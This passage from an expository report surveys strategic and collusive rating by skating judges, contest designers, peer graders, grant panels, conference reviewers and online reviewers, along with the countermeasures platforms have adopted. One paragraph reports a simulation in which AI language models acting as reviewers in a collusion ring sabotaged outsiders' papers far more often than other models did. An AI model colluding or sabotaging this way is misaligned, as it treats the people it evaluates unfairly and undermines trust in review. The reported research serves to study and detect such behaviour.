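On a nine-judge panel, even 0.14% from each foreign judge would add up to about 37% of the total benefit of having a compatriot judge, compared with 52% before the quality controls and 70–75% in Zitzewitz's data. At championships where the ISU draws the panels at random, the estimate is again 0.27%, but with only 30 such competitions, the true figure could be zero or more than twice as large. Liu and Shen's results therefore weaken the case for vote trading without ruling it out.

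The two sets of scores also come from different periods. Zitzewitz's original data cover the seasons around the 2002 scandal, under a scoring system that the ISU has since replaced, so trading may have been more common then. He also answered the objection about quality by noting that, in the 2003–2009 data, skaters with a compatriot judge did not have higher base values or fewer deductions for falls, as they might have if they had skated better. Neither author can tell a deal from courtesy, because judges who know that their colleagues will see the marks may be kind to their colleagues' skaters without getting anything in return.

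### Redrawing the 2026 Olympic panels

The ice dance competition at the 2026 Winter Olympics shows how much the choice of judges can matter. Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France beat Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States by 0.46 points in the rhythm dance and 0.97 in the free dance. The French judge sat on both panels, and the American judge sat only on the free dance panel. The French judge's free dance marks put the Americans 7.71 points behind, but five of the other eight judges had them ahead.

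Nine of the thirteen available judges scored the rhythm dance. The other four scored the free dance along with five of the original nine. The draw could have produced 90,090 different pairs of panels, and Liu and Shen estimated the result for each. Judges who had actually scored the event kept their marks, with a small adjustment for their new colleagues. Liu and Shen gave the others the average view of judges from outside the medallists' countries, and added the usual premiums and penalties. The table shows how often the French couple came first in each dance when the simulation also included ordinary disagreement between judges.

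| Judges on the panel | French couple first in rhythm dance | French couple first in free dance |
|---|---|---|
| French judge only | 64.8% | 85.0% |
| Both French and American judges | 41.8% | 74.5% |
| Neither judge | 24.1% | 64.2% |
| American judge only | 11.6% | 48.7% |

The champion changed in 45–57% of draws with bias. Much of this would happen with honest judges too, since random disagreement alone changed the champion in 32–34% of draws in a separate simulation without bias. The 57% comes from a version that left out random disagreement, so the comparable figure with bias is about 45%. The gap of 11 to 13 percentage points only roughly measures the effect of bias, because the two simulations start from different estimates of how well the couples skated. In the women's event, the champion changed in 20–27% of draws with bias and in 14–19% with honest disagreement alone. The men's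 and pairs' champions had won by more than ten points and kept their titles in every draw.

The ISU drops the highest and lowest marks for each element, and one might expect this to remove a biased judge's influence. Liu and Shen calculated how much it removes from a nine-judge panel on which eight judges are honest and one adds a premium. In a plain mean, each mark counts for a ninth. After trimming, each surviving mark counts for a seventh, so a biased mark has more weight if it survives and none if it doesn't. Compared with a plain mean, the share of any small increase in the premium that gets through is, on average,

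(9/7) × (1 − P(highest) − P(lowest))

where the two probabilities are the chances that the biased judge gives the highest or the lowest mark. With no premium, each chance is one in nine and the formula gives exactly 1, so the first small amount of bias gets through in full. If the premium grows until the chances are 30% and 3%, about 86% of any further increase gets through. Over the whole premium, Liu and Shen found that 97% gets through for the median judge and 87.5% for a judge more biased than 95% of the others. A typical premium is small compared with honest disagreement, so it seldom makes the biased mark the highest.

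Most skaters gain much less than the ice dance title when the draw puts a compatriot on the judging panel. At championships with randomly drawn panels, having a compatriot judge in both segments improved a skater's final position by about three quarters of a place in a field of 30.

### Tests an organiser can copy

An organiser needs to know who gave each score, the order in which raters saw the entries, the standings at the time, and which raters had ties to which contestants, such as a shared country, employer or team.

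1. Compare each rater's score for a tied contestant with the other raters' scores for the same performance, after subtracting the rater's usual leniency. Zitzewitz estimates that 20 to 25 performances are enough to detect a bias as large as the one in figure skating before 2002. The result measures favouritism but not its motive, and Liu and Shen warn against using such estimates to rank individual judges, because they are unstable for judges with few scores.

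2. Randomise the order of entries and check whether the premium changes between early and late ones. This takes far more data. Liu and Shen used about 46,000 scores from competitions with a random order.

3. Compare how raters score a favourite's rivals while the favourite can still win and after the favourite has dropped out. A penalty that disappears at that point is hard to blame on taste.

4. Compare the scores that untied raters give the same contestant with and without a tied colleague on the panel. Lower scores when the colleague is present suggest compensation, and higher ones suggest trading or courtesy. Random panels make this comparison much more reliable. Without them, the organiser must allow for changes in the contestant's quality.

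5. Repeat the analysis with something that should not matter. Zitzewitz checked whether skaters scored higher when more judges shared one of their initials, and they did not. If a meaningless tie like that also seems to raise scores, the method is at fault.

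## Checking for strategy where competitors rate each other

In design contests, university courses and scientific conferences, the people who score the entries often have entries of their own. They have a stronger temptation to score strategically than a skating judge who wants a compatriot to win but isn't competing. Researchers can also make a comparison that is rarely possible in sport, because the same person may rate entries sometimes as a competitor and sometimes not. If someone's scores change only when they have something to win, taste is unlikely to explain the change.

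### Threadless designers in and out of the running

Riedl and colleagues had about 38 million ratings that 74,525 designers gave to 154,086 T-shirt designs in 511 weekly Threadless contests. The average designer rated in nine contests but entered only one or two. About 30 million of the ratings came from weeks when the rater had no design in the contest, and Riedl and colleagues treat those as sincere.

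Their model splits the chance that a designer gives a particular entry zero stars, the lowest score, into three parts:

chance of zero stars = rater's usual severity + entry's usual reception + change when competing

Suppose bystanders give an entry zero stars 20% of the time, and one designer usually gives zeros 10 percentage points more often than others. The model predicts that this designer will give the entry zero stars 30% of the time. If the figure is 35% in weeks when the designer competes, the extra 5 points are the change when competing. An average over millions of votes can reveal such a change, even though no single vote can.

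On average, designers were slightly kinder to rivals when competing, with a 0.8 percentage point lower chance of giving them zero stars than when they were bystanders. Three quarters of entrants rated their own designs, and 97% of those ratings were five stars, while designs by other people averaged 1.8 stars.

The average hides a difference between strong and weak designers. Riedl and colleagues measured a designer's skill by the average rating of their earlier entries. In percentage points, their estimates for the change when competing work out as

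−7.1 + 1.2 × rater's skill + 1.9 × rival's skill

Two designers of ordinary skill, about 2.3 stars each, are about as likely to give each other zeros when they compete as when they don't. Two one-star designers are 4 points less likely to do so when they compete, and two four-star designers are 5.3 points more likely. The largest increase Riedl and colleagues report is about 6 points. Only a few thousand of the nearly 19 million ratings behind these estimates involved designers averaging 3.5 stars or more, so the figures for the very best designers are mostly extrapolated from the middle of the scale.

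The pattern fits what a selfish rater would do. A zero rating takes four stars from a rival who deserves four but only one from a rival who deserves one, and a strong designer is the most likely to benefit when another strong designer falls. Self-promotion helps weak designers most, because five stars add more to a poor design than to a good one, and skilled designers did promote themselves less.

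Personal feuds could produce some of the same zeros. To check, Riedl and colleagues looked at pairs of designers who had encountered each other's work at least ten times, and adjusted for how the two usually rated each other. Skilled designers still became harsher than less skilled ones when they competed.

### Two rule changes in 2005

Designers might also become harsher without being strategic, because someone who has just spent days on their own design may notice more flaws in other people's. In July 2005, Threadless doubled the prize from $500 to $1,000 without warning, which raised the reward for winning without changing how much designers knew about design.

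Over the next six months, competitors' chance of giving a zero rose by 2.2 percentage points relative to bystanders'. When Riedl and colleagues repeated the calculation with a false date four weeks before the real one, they estimated a fall of 0.9 points, so the rise doesn't look like the continuation of an existing trend.

Even after the prize grew, the average competitor was less likely than a bystander to give a zero. The gap was 3.7 points in the six months before the change and 1.5 points afterwards, so the larger prize removed more than half of competitors' leniency. It may also have attracted more ruthless designers. The model doesn't rule this out, because it adjusts for a person's general severity but not for severity that appears only when that person competes.

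After an earlier rule change, designers who rated their own work did so sooner. In April 2005, Threadless began removing designs before the end of the week if they averaged below 1.5 stars after about 100 votes. On average, these designers rated their own work 43% of the way through the sequence of votes before the change and 25% of the way through afterward, which was early enough to help a weak design survive the cutoff.

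Designers evidently thought about what their votes would do. But the timing doesn't show that the five stars were insincere, because a designer who believed in the design would have hurried too. The vote also helped only a little, since one five-star rating among 100 raises an average of 1.5 by less than 0.04.

### Effects on the winners and on who stayed

Riedl and colleagues recalculated the contest results without the competitors' ratings, and the top-rated design changed in 12% of contests. Removing any large group of ratings reshuffles a close ranking, and removing a similar number of ratings by randomly chosen people changed the top design in 10.7% of contests. The gap was much wider in close contests, where the top design changed 25% of the time without competitors' ratings, compared with 13.8% for the random removals.

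Self-promotion mattered less. Leaving out everyone who had rated their own design changed the winner in only 7 of the 511 contests. Most entrants gave themselves five stars, so doing it gave few of them an advantage.

Sabotage may also have affected which designers kept competing. Riedl and colleagues estimated how many more zeros each entry received from competitors than neutral raters would have given it. Designers who suffered one standard deviation more sabotage by this measure were about 16% less likely to enter the next contest if they were in the least skilled fifth, and about 12% more likely if they were in the most skilled fifth.

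Riedl and colleagues suggest that skilled designers find fierce competition exciting, or take sabotage as a sign that others see them as serious rivals. This is speculative, because Threadless designers saw only an average rating after the voting ended and could not know who had given zeros, or why.

They also conclude that a contest organiser may do better to tolerate some strategic rating than to eliminate it. That advice suits a company that depends on a core of strong designers, but an organiser who wants to keep beginners has reason to reject it. The least skilled designers were also about 17% more likely to return, though, when the ratings they received were one standard deviation more lenient.

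### Laboratory contests and promotions at work

Threadless designers chose when to compete, but in a laboratory the experimenter can make that choice for them. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, built a small imitation of scientific publishing in which participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted them to exhibitions. Balietti describes the procedure in *Here’s how competition makes peer review more unfair*, published in The Conversation.

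The 144 participants drew a picture each round, chose an exhibition for it, and scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10 without knowing who had drawn them. Pictures with high scores went on display and earned their creators money. In one version, every displayed picture earned the same fixed amount, so reviewers lost no money when someone else's picture was displayed. In the competitive version, the winners shared the reward. With a pot of $12, for example, three winners would get $4 each, and a fourth would reduce everyone's share to $3.

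Reviewers in the competitive version gave lower scores to pictures submitted to the same exhibition as their own. When rewards were fixed, reviewers scored direct competitors and other people about equally, according to Olckers and Walsh. The shared reward explains this difference better than a dislike of pictures that resembled their own, which would have lowered competitors' scores in both versions.

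Competition also made reviewers disagree more and led creators to be more inventive. To check how well reviewers had chosen, Balietti and colleagues collected 23,627 ratings of the pictures from people online who had no stake in the game. Reviewers in the competitive version rejected more pictures, but the displayed ones were no better on average, because the reviewers had also rejected more of the good ones.

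People who sabotage their competitors' ratings seem to prefer scores that nobody can check. In an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues that Olckers and Walsh describe, students prepared letters for posting, then counted one another's letters and rated the quality of the work. When these reports determined who got a bonus, students under-counted their peers' letters and marked down the quality. They relied more on the quality ratings for sabotage, since a low rating could be passed off as a matter of opinion.

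Huang and colleagues found that employees gave lower grades to co-workers who were eligible for the same promotion, and tended to inflate the grades of those who weren't. The Threadless designers also rated close rivals harshly and everyone else generously. An organiser who looked only at a rater's average score could miss this, because the deflated and inflated scores can cancel out.

The prize rules determine who counts as a close rival. Leibbrandt and colleagues ran a contest among groups of two men and two women. Participants reported one another's output, and the two best performers earned more. When the rules guaranteed at least one of the higher payments to a woman, women under-reported other women's work more often. Men under-reported women's and men's work equally.

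### A test for manipulated rankings

A rater who lowers some scores and raises others may still give marks that look normal overall. The test in *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) therefore ignores how harsh the marks are and checks whether people's rankings help their own work. It suits a course in which each student ranks a few classmates' assignments and a known rule combines the rankings.

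1. Note where a reviewer's own work finishes in the combined ranking.
2. Work out where it would have finished, on average, if the reviewer had put the assigned works in a random order.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first. If the work finished 6th and would have averaged 7.5th, the result is −1.5, meaning that the reviewer's ranking helped it by one and a half places.
4. Add up the results for all reviewers.
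5. Pretend that each reviewer wrote a different work, though never one they reviewed, and calculate the total again. Repeat this with, say, 100 random reassignments.
6. If the real total is lower than about 95% of the pretend ones, conclude that some reviewers took their own work into account.

An honest ranking can by chance help the reviewer's own work. But an honest reviewer would have given the same ranking whichever work was theirs, so the real total should look like the pretend ones. Stelmakh and colleagues prove that the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

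The proof assumes that the organiser assigns works to reviewers at random, apart from excluding conflicts of interest, and that reviewers' honest opinions are unrelated to what they submitted. The second assumption can fail if a student who likes an unusual method uses it in their own assignment and also sincerely ranks similar assignments highly. The 5% guarantee then no longer covers that class. Stelmakh and colleagues simulated a different failure, in which reviewers who submitted better work were also more accurate, and false alarms stayed within the limit.

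An experiment with 55 students from a graduate AI course at Carnegie Mellon University checked whether the test catches real manipulation. Each student played one of 20 contestants, whose work had a quality from 1 to 20. The student knew their own quality and that of four others, and had to rank those four. The Borda count combined all 20 rankings. Because the students were told to manipulate, the experiment shows how people do it but not how often they would choose to.

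Half the students began by reversing the true order, which on average gained them nothing. Reversing helps strong contestants because it moves their closest rivals to the bottom, but it harms weak ones because it moves their closest rivals to the top. The better strategy is to rank the others by how far their quality is from your own, with the farthest first. A student with a quality of 10 who must rank contestants of quality 16, 12, 7 and 2 should put the 2 first, then the 16, the 7 and the 12.

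With feedback after each round and a hint after the second, nearly everyone found this strategy. The table shows the share of students who used it, among those whose strategy Stelmakh and colleagues could identify, and how often the test then detected manipulation in random groups of 20 students. In one version of the test, the organiser also supplies honest rankings of the same works, such as an instructor's.

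| Round | Opponents | Students who put close rivals last | Detected with honest rankings | Detected without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest computer players | 37% | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | Honest computer players | 53% | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | Honest computer players | 93% | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | Honest computer players | 96% | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | Other students | 78% | 9% | 8% |

Without honest rankings, the test detected manipulation little more often than its 5% false-alarm rate, and sometimes less. The test is designed to detect manipulation that succeeds. Students in the first four rounds were responding to honest players, but this version evaluated their rankings alongside those of other manipulators, against whom the same strategy often fails. Even with honest rankings, the test did poorly in round 5, largely because of bad luck in who ranked whom. In simulations with 1,000 other random assignments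 per round, the version with honest rankings detected manipulation at well above the false-alarm rate in every round.

An instructor could make the test useful by grading the assignments independently, though an instructor who can grade a whole class has less need of peer grades. Without independent grades, the instructor can combine results from several years of the same course. Either way, the result applies to the class as a whole and doesn't justify accusing a particular student.

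The game also shows why rankings are harder to exploit than scores. A saboteur who gives scores can give every rival the minimum, but a saboteur who gives rankings has to know roughly where their own work stands, and a wrong guess can promote a rival.

### Grants awarded by colleagues and competitors

Members of a grant panel usually aren't competing for the money they award, so researchers have mostly looked for favouritism towards applicants with ties to a panellist. Much of the debate began in Sweden, where the Medical Research Council barred committee members from scoring applicants they had ties to. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) found that the other members still gave these applicants higher scores than their publication records predicted. *Persistent nepotism in peer-review* (Sandström and Hällsten, 2008) repeated the analysis with later applications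 and put the advantage at about 15%. Kwon (2021) reported in *Nature* on an analysis of European Research Council grants in which applicants from a panellist's institution were also more likely to be funded.

Taste, familiarity or quality could explain these measured differences, as in figure skating. A strong institution supplies both panellists and good applicants, and a publication record captures only part of an application's quality. None of the three analyses had anything like a random starting order to separate these explanations from a wish to please a colleague.

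The motive is easier to identify when the applicants review each other. Olckers and Walsh describe a field experiment by Hussam and colleagues in which entrepreneurs in India ranked one another by profitability. The rankings were much less accurate when they influenced who would receive a business grant. The entrepreneurs also moved friends and relatives up the rankings, especially when the grant was at stake. Only the consequences of the ranking had changed, so neither ignorance nor a settled good opinion of friends explains the difference.

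Research funders have used a similar arrangement. In 2009, Merrifield and Saari proposed that astronomers who apply for telescope time should rank one another's proposals. The US National Science Foundation later tried this with research grants, adding a bonus for reviewers whose rankings agreed with other people's, and UK Research and Innovation has also tried reviews by fellow applicants. All these applicants have a reason to mark down close rivals. The Indian entrepreneurs' rankings are weak evidence of how often scientists do so, because the entrepreneurs knew the people they were ranking, many of whom were friends or family.

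A funder could check for strategic ranking by copying the Indian experiment and asking some applicants, chosen at random, for rankings that will not affect the awards. Comparing the applicants' ranking with an ordinary panel's would reveal less, because honest reviewers disagree so much that a few strategic scores would be hard to detect. In 2021, two independent committees reviewed the same papers for the AI conference NeurIPS and reached different decisions on 23% of them. None of the 16 empirical studies of peer mechanisms that Olckers and Walsh list covers telescope time or research grants.

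Proof of favouritism would not by itself justify going back to panels. Olckers and Walsh cite research which found that village chiefs in Malawi gave more food subsidies to their relatives. The researchers still judged that local selection could be the best option available, because outsiders knew less about who needed help.

### Collusion rings at conferences

At large AI conferences, most reviewers are also authors. A group of them can trade votes by forming a *collusion ring*, whose members arrange to review one another's papers and give them high scores. If A praises B's paper, B praises C's and C praises A's, a search for pairs who praise each other will miss the ring.

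Most of the public evidence of collusion comes from insiders. Olckers and Walsh, among others, cite the computer scientist Michael Littman's 2021 account of collusion rings in computer science. The Conversation reports a related problem at journals, some of which let authors suggest reviewers who turned out to be accomplices or the authors themselves using secret accounts. These cases show that collusion happens, but not what share of reviews it affects.

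Rings are hard to count because their members' scores may not look unusual. An enthusiastic review next to two lukewarm ones is common at a conference where honest committees disagree about nearly a quarter of papers. Conferences also ask reviewers which papers they would like to review, and a request for a friend's paper looks much like a request for a paper in the reviewer's own speciality. Olckers and Walsh note that Jecmen and colleagues tried to detect rings from these requests and found it difficult.

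New rules may make a low score more damaging to a rival. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of ICLR 2027, another large AI conference. An author may submit at most 20 papers, anyone who submits three or more must review at least six, and only authors with accepted papers at major conferences count as qualified reviewers. A low score can therefore keep a rival from qualifying as a reviewer as well as from publishing.

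Li and colleagues simulated 6,660 conferences to see what strategic reviewers could gain under such rules. They matched the acceptance rate and the amount of honest disagreement to real conferences, but based the misconduct on their own assumptions. A simulated saboteur lowers a paper's score by two steps, and a ring member gives an ally's paper the top score.

For each 1% of reviews that were dishonest, collusion changed 4.4% of the list of accepted papers, and sabotage changed 0.7%. Colluders praise a chosen paper, but any rejected paper might take the place that sabotage frees. Suppose 100 rejected papers have an equal chance of taking it. A lone saboteur who wrote two of them gains a 2% chance of having one accepted. If the saboteur belongs to a ring of five whose members have two each, the ring gains a 10% chance at the same risk of discovery. Ring members in the simulation marked down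 outsiders 12 to 23 percentage points more often than other reviewers did.

Sabotage weakened the correlation between scores and the papers' quality by 0.20, while collusion left it almost unchanged. An organiser who checks only that correlation could therefore miss a collusion ring that is getting its members' papers accepted.

A collusion ring's success depended mostly on whether its members were assigned to review one another's papers. In a pool of 10,000 reviewers, collusion got 0.24% of a 20-member ring's papers accepted when the conference assigned reviewers at random, and 71% when it granted 30% of members' requests to review an ally's paper. When rings of several sizes competed, members of rings of five or fewer had fewer papers accepted than if nobody had colluded.

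Li and colleagues also had AI language models play the reviewers. Under one set of rules, DeepSeek models in a ring took 75% of their opportunities to sabotage outsiders, compared with 12% for models outside the ring. When the researchers instructed ring members to care only about their own papers, their rate fell to 39%, still more than three times the rate outside the ring. The models had no careers or friendships to protect, so these percentages don't show how often scientists sabotage outsiders.

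### Do reviewers offset one another's scores?

There is little direct evidence that grant or conference reviewers exaggerate to cancel out colleagues' scores. The contest studies above mostly measure sabotage and self-promotion. Threadless hid the average rating until voting ended, so a designer who wanted to offset other people's praise had to guess how much there had been.

The Swedish committees come closest, but they adjusted scores in the opposite direction. The colleague with the conflict of interest had not voted, so the remaining members had nothing to cancel if they wanted a fair result. They still gave the applicant extra points, as if to make up for the colleague's missing vote.

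Some students in the ranking game planned their rankings around the false rankings they expected from others. In the last round, when students knew that their opponents were also manipulating, 16% of those with an identifiable strategy used one designed to beat people who put their closest rivals last. These students were trying to improve their own position rather than restore a fair result.

On a real panel, compensation is easy to confuse with persuasion. In one experiment, 277 faculty members at US medical schools scored applications and then saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers. They changed their own scores in 47% of cases. Reviewers who find a colleague's score convincing move towards it, while those who want to cancel it move away, so counting changes is not enough to detect compensation.

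A funder that collects scores before and after discussion could look for compensatory voting. If a reviewer gives an application a 4 on the NIH scale, sees two colleagues give it a 1, and then changes to a 7, compensation is a plausible reason. The discussion may also have exposed a flaw in the application, so the funder would need to compare many such cases with ones where colleagues' scores were close to the reviewer's own. It could also choose at random which reviewers see their colleagues' scores before the final vote. If reviewers move away from extreme scores only when they can see them, the discussion itself is unlikely to be the cause.

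## Deciding what raters and the public may see

Hiding scores until judges have voted hinders compensatory voting, because a judge who wants to offset colleagues' scores has to know or guess them first. Hiding raters' names afterwards hinders revenge and vote trading, since a seller who wants to punish a bad review has to find out who wrote it, and a judge who trades votes has to find out which score came from the partner to check that the bargain was kept. Threadless hid the average score until voting closed, and AI leaderboards hide the models' names until a visitor has voted. But shoppers want to see scores before they buy, and outsiders need to know who gave each score to check for favouritism.

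Online reviews provide the best evidence on these choices, because a website can show different information to randomly chosen users and record what they do next.

### One false vote on a news site

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment on a site where users post news links, comment on them and vote comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers randomly assigned about 100,000 new comments to get an artificial up-vote, an artificial down-vote or neither, so any later difference between the groups came from that first vote and not from the quality of the comments.

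After a false up-vote, the next person to see the comment was 32% more likely to vote it up. For example, if 5% of first viewers would normally vote a comment up, 6.6% would after the false vote. The extra up-votes accumulated, and these comments' final scores were 25% higher on average. Users did not vote them down more often than other comments, so they don't seem to have tried to cancel the false vote.

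A false down-vote attracted some further down-votes, but also extra up-votes that outweighed them. Aral told MIT News, in *How online ratings affect your judgment*, that people are more sceptical of negative influence and more likely to "correct" it.

Many of these corrections may have been sincere, though they look like compensatory voting. A reader who likes a comment but wouldn't normally vote might cast an honest up-vote after seeing an unfairly low score. Another reader might think the comment mediocre and vote it up just to bring the score back to zero, which is compensation. The experiment counted votes, so it can't separate the two. Muchnik and colleagues attribute the herding after false up-votes to a mixture of changed opinions and higher turnout.

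Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that early ratings influence later ones. Two equally good comments can end up with different scores because a friend of one author voted first. An organiser who shows the running score can expect voters to correct some unfairly low ratings, but not unfairly high ones. The herding also varied with the topic and with whether voters were viewing the opinions of friends or enemies. Users of this site tended to vote up anyway, so the pattern might differ on a site with harsher users.

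### Votes that depend on an item's rank

Amazon asks shoppers whether a product review was helpful and uses the answers to help rank the reviews. In *Was this review helpful to you?*, Sipos, Ghosh and Joachims (2014) found that the answers depended partly on the review's current rank. A review received more votes when its rank was wrong, and those votes were more positive if it ranked lower than it deserved and more negative if it ranked higher.

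Suppose a review deserves first place but appears fifth. Readers who think it should be higher click "yes", and it rises. Once it reaches the top, they have less reason to click. The votes push each review towards its proper place, but they are a poor measure of quality, because an excellent review that started at the top may collect less praise than a decent one that started near the bottom.

Voters sometimes go along with a number they can see. In 2009, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues compared Amazon reviews that had almost the same text but different star ratings. Readers found the review with the rating closer to the product's average more helpful. Voters seem to push against a displayed rank but agree with a displayed average, so an organiser can't assume that every visible number has the same effect.

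An organiser who needs to measure quality can show some visitors the items in random order and count only their votes. Those visitors get a less useful page, and the count takes longer to become reliable.

### Fear of retaliation on eBay

Until spring 2007, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other as positive, neutral or negative, and the site published each rating immediately. A seller who received a negative rating could give the buyer one in return. Since many buyers also sold things, a bad rating could reduce their future sales.

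Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels looked for signs of this in about 700,000 transactions from seven countries (*Engineering Trust*, 2012). About 70% of traders left a rating. If each side had decided independently, both would have left one in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of transactions, but both did in 64%. The correlation between the two sides' ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means complete agreement, was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. A deal that disappoints both sides could explain some of this agreement, but not why it depends on who rates first.

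The timing also suggests that sellers were retaliating. When both sides left bad ratings, the seller rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who responded to a negative rating with one of their own typically did so within a day.

Retaliation made up less than 1.2% of the cases in which both sides left ratings, but the threat of it affected many more. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions. Yet in samples from the United States and Germany, more than 98% of buyers' ratings were positive. Some unhappy buyers left no rating, and others waited for the seller to rate first.

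Bolton and colleagues advised eBay on two possible fixes. The first was to make ratings *blind* by publishing neither side's rating until both had submitted one or a deadline had passed. The second was to keep the open ratings and add a more detailed rating that only buyers could give and sellers couldn't trace.

They tested both on 192 students in a trading game. In each round, three bidders competed for a seller's product. The winner paid, and the seller then chose what quality to deliver, from 0 to 100%. Every student sometimes bought and sometimes sold. The table compares the results. A seller's feedback score is positive ratings minus negative ones, and high quality means at least 90%.

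| Result | Open ratings | Blind ratings | Open ratings plus hidden buyer ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | About 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | About 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a feedback score of 10 | About 50% | About 80% | About 80% |
| Gain in the total value of trade over open ratings | – | 16%, not statistically significant | 27% |

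Both repairs made a good score more trustworthy. But blind ratings reduced participation, because traders could no longer earn a good rating by giving one first. Blind ratings also have a weakness that the game did not include. A dishonest seller can keep complaints hidden until the deadline by refusing to rate anyone, and go on cheating new buyers until then.

eBay chose the second repair in 2007. Buyers could now answer four questions, such as how accurate the description was, on a five-point scale. Sellers saw only their averages, and only after at least ten ratings. When a buyer left an open negative rating, the chance that the seller retaliated was 46.8%. When a buyer left the lowest hidden rating but a positive open one, it was 0.4%.

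Honesty improved mainly in the hidden ratings. About 15% of buyers who gave the lowest hidden rating still left a positive open one, and so did 30% of those who gave the second lowest. Most sellers kept a perfect open record, but very few had a perfect hidden average. The change did not significantly affect how often people left open ratings. Buyers who left an open rating also gave a hidden one about 70% of the time.

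In May 2008, eBay went further and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings at all. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018) found that marketplace quality improved. They attribute between 49% and 77% of the improvement to bad sellers leaving or losing business, and the rest to sellers behaving better. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, also found that buyers became more satisfied after eBay reduced the strategic bias in buyers' ratings, but found no increase in the number of sellers who left. A bad seller can lose customers without closing the account, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

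One-sided ratings suited eBay because buyers pay before the seller ships and so have fewer chances to cheat. One-sided ratings would be riskier on a site where customers stay in someone's home.

### Airbnb's simultaneous reviews

Airbnb needs hosts and guests to warn others about bad behaviour, so it tried blind reviews. RentACoder, a site for freelance programmers, had already switched to them in 2005. According to Bolton and colleagues, the correlation between the ratings that programmers and their clients gave each other then fell from 0.62 to 0.21. The average rating hardly changed, but programmers received fewer ratings.

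RentACoder changed the rule for everyone at once, whereas Airbnb ran a randomised experiment in May and June 2014. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) analyses that experiment. For one group, the site kept publishing each review immediately. For the other, it hid both reviews until guest and host had each submitted theirs. If only one of them did, the site published that review two weeks after checkout, according to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*.

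*Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that guests in the blind group gave 31% fewer one-star ratings. They could no longer respond to a lukewarm review from the host with one star. Blind reviews also encouraged milder criticism. Guests wrote 12% more reviews with negative text, and hosts wrote 17% more.

The change was smaller than these percentages suggest. The share of guests' reviews with five stars fell from 74% to 73%, and the share with negative text rose from 13% to 14%.

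Participation rose, with hosts about 10% more likely to leave a review and guests about 2% more likely. Holtz and Fradkin attribute this to curiosity, since submitting a review was the quickest way to read the other side's. People also responded sooner. Once the other side had reviewed, guests were 39% more likely to submit their own review within a day, and hosts were 74% more likely. The students in the trading game had less to be curious about, because a rating had only three possible values and no text.

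Fradkin and colleagues found no sign that the more honest reviews helped guests avoid bad hosts. A shift of one percentage point may be too small to help anyone tell two hosts apart. Airbnb nevertheless introduced simultaneous reviews across the site in July 2014.

Blind reviews also do little about people who never write a review. In a second Airbnb experiment, the company offered a $25 coupon to half of the guests who hadn't left a review many days after their trip. The coupon raised the review rate by 70%, and the share of five-star reviews was eight percentage points lower. The guests who hadn't been leaving reviews were less satisfied on average.

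Sympathy can distort ratings too. Public ratings on the freelance site Upwork rose steadily for nine years, and by 2014, 80.7% of them were between 4.75 and 5 stars. Clients felt bad about giving a low score that might lose someone work, and as low scores became rarer, each one did more damage. Private feedback, which other clients couldn't see, did not rise in the same way. A platform can use private feedback to find poor performers, but customers then have to trust the platform's judgement.

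### Paid praise and organised attacks

Hiding other people's scores doesn't stop a rater who has already decided what score to give. A paid reviewer gives five stars whatever the average is, just as the baker's brother always gives the cake a 10.

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. The products' average ratings and numbers of reviews rose briefly. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, the averages fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, especially for new products. This suggests that many of the products were poor, and that some customers bought them before other customers' real reviews brought the ratings down.

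Recruiters and reviewers in this trade now use AI tools such as ChatGPT to write reviews and avoid removal. Closing the channels they use to communicate has been an effective countermeasure.

Voters in the news site experiment corrected a false down-vote but not a false up-vote, which suggests why paid praise is hard to undo. But they faced only one false vote at a time. An organised attack can involve far more votes than casual visitors will offset, and its victims may then organise a campaign of their own.

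This happened to *The Promise*, a film about the Armenian genocide. TeleRead's *One star review activism is still a contentious issue* (2017) reports that people who deny the genocide gave the film 100,000 one-star votes on IMDb. The filmmakers asked supporters to vote it back up, and its rating rose from 4.2 to 5 out of 10.

If IMDb used a plain mean and every supporter gave a 10, it would take 80,000 supporters to bring 100,000 ones up to an average of 5:

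(100,000 × 1 + 80,000 × 10) / 180,000 = 5

A film that everyone found mediocre could have the same average. As with the five critics who all compensated, the scores moved to the ends of the scale and stopped describing the film. Supporters who loved the film voted sincerely, while those who gave a 10 to cancel a 1 were compensating. The visible average let both campaigns easily see how many more votes they needed.

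IMDb said at the time that there was not much it could do. It publishes a weighted average, in which some votes count less than others, but keeps the exact method secret. Secrecy makes the formula harder to exploit, but it also prevents users from checking whether the site has treated an unpopular opinion as an attack.

Valve, which runs the computer game shop Steam, chose a more open method in 2019. When its staff decide that a burst of reviews is about something other than the game, they leave reviews from that period out of the game's score. Anyone can still read the reviews, see that Valve has excluded them and choose to include them again. However, honest reviews from the same days also stop counting by default.

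The law has also become stricter. A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans buying and selling fake reviews, and a British ban followed in April 2025. These rules are aimed at businesses that fake or buy reviews, so they don't stop thousands of unpaid people from giving one star to a film they haven't seen.

### Hiding judges' names in figure skating

After the vote-trading scandal of 2002, the ISU stopped telling the public which judge had given which mark. It argued that a judge under pressure to help a foreign skater could then secretly break the deal. It also began leaving out some judges' marks at random, so that colluding judges couldn't be sure all their marks would count.

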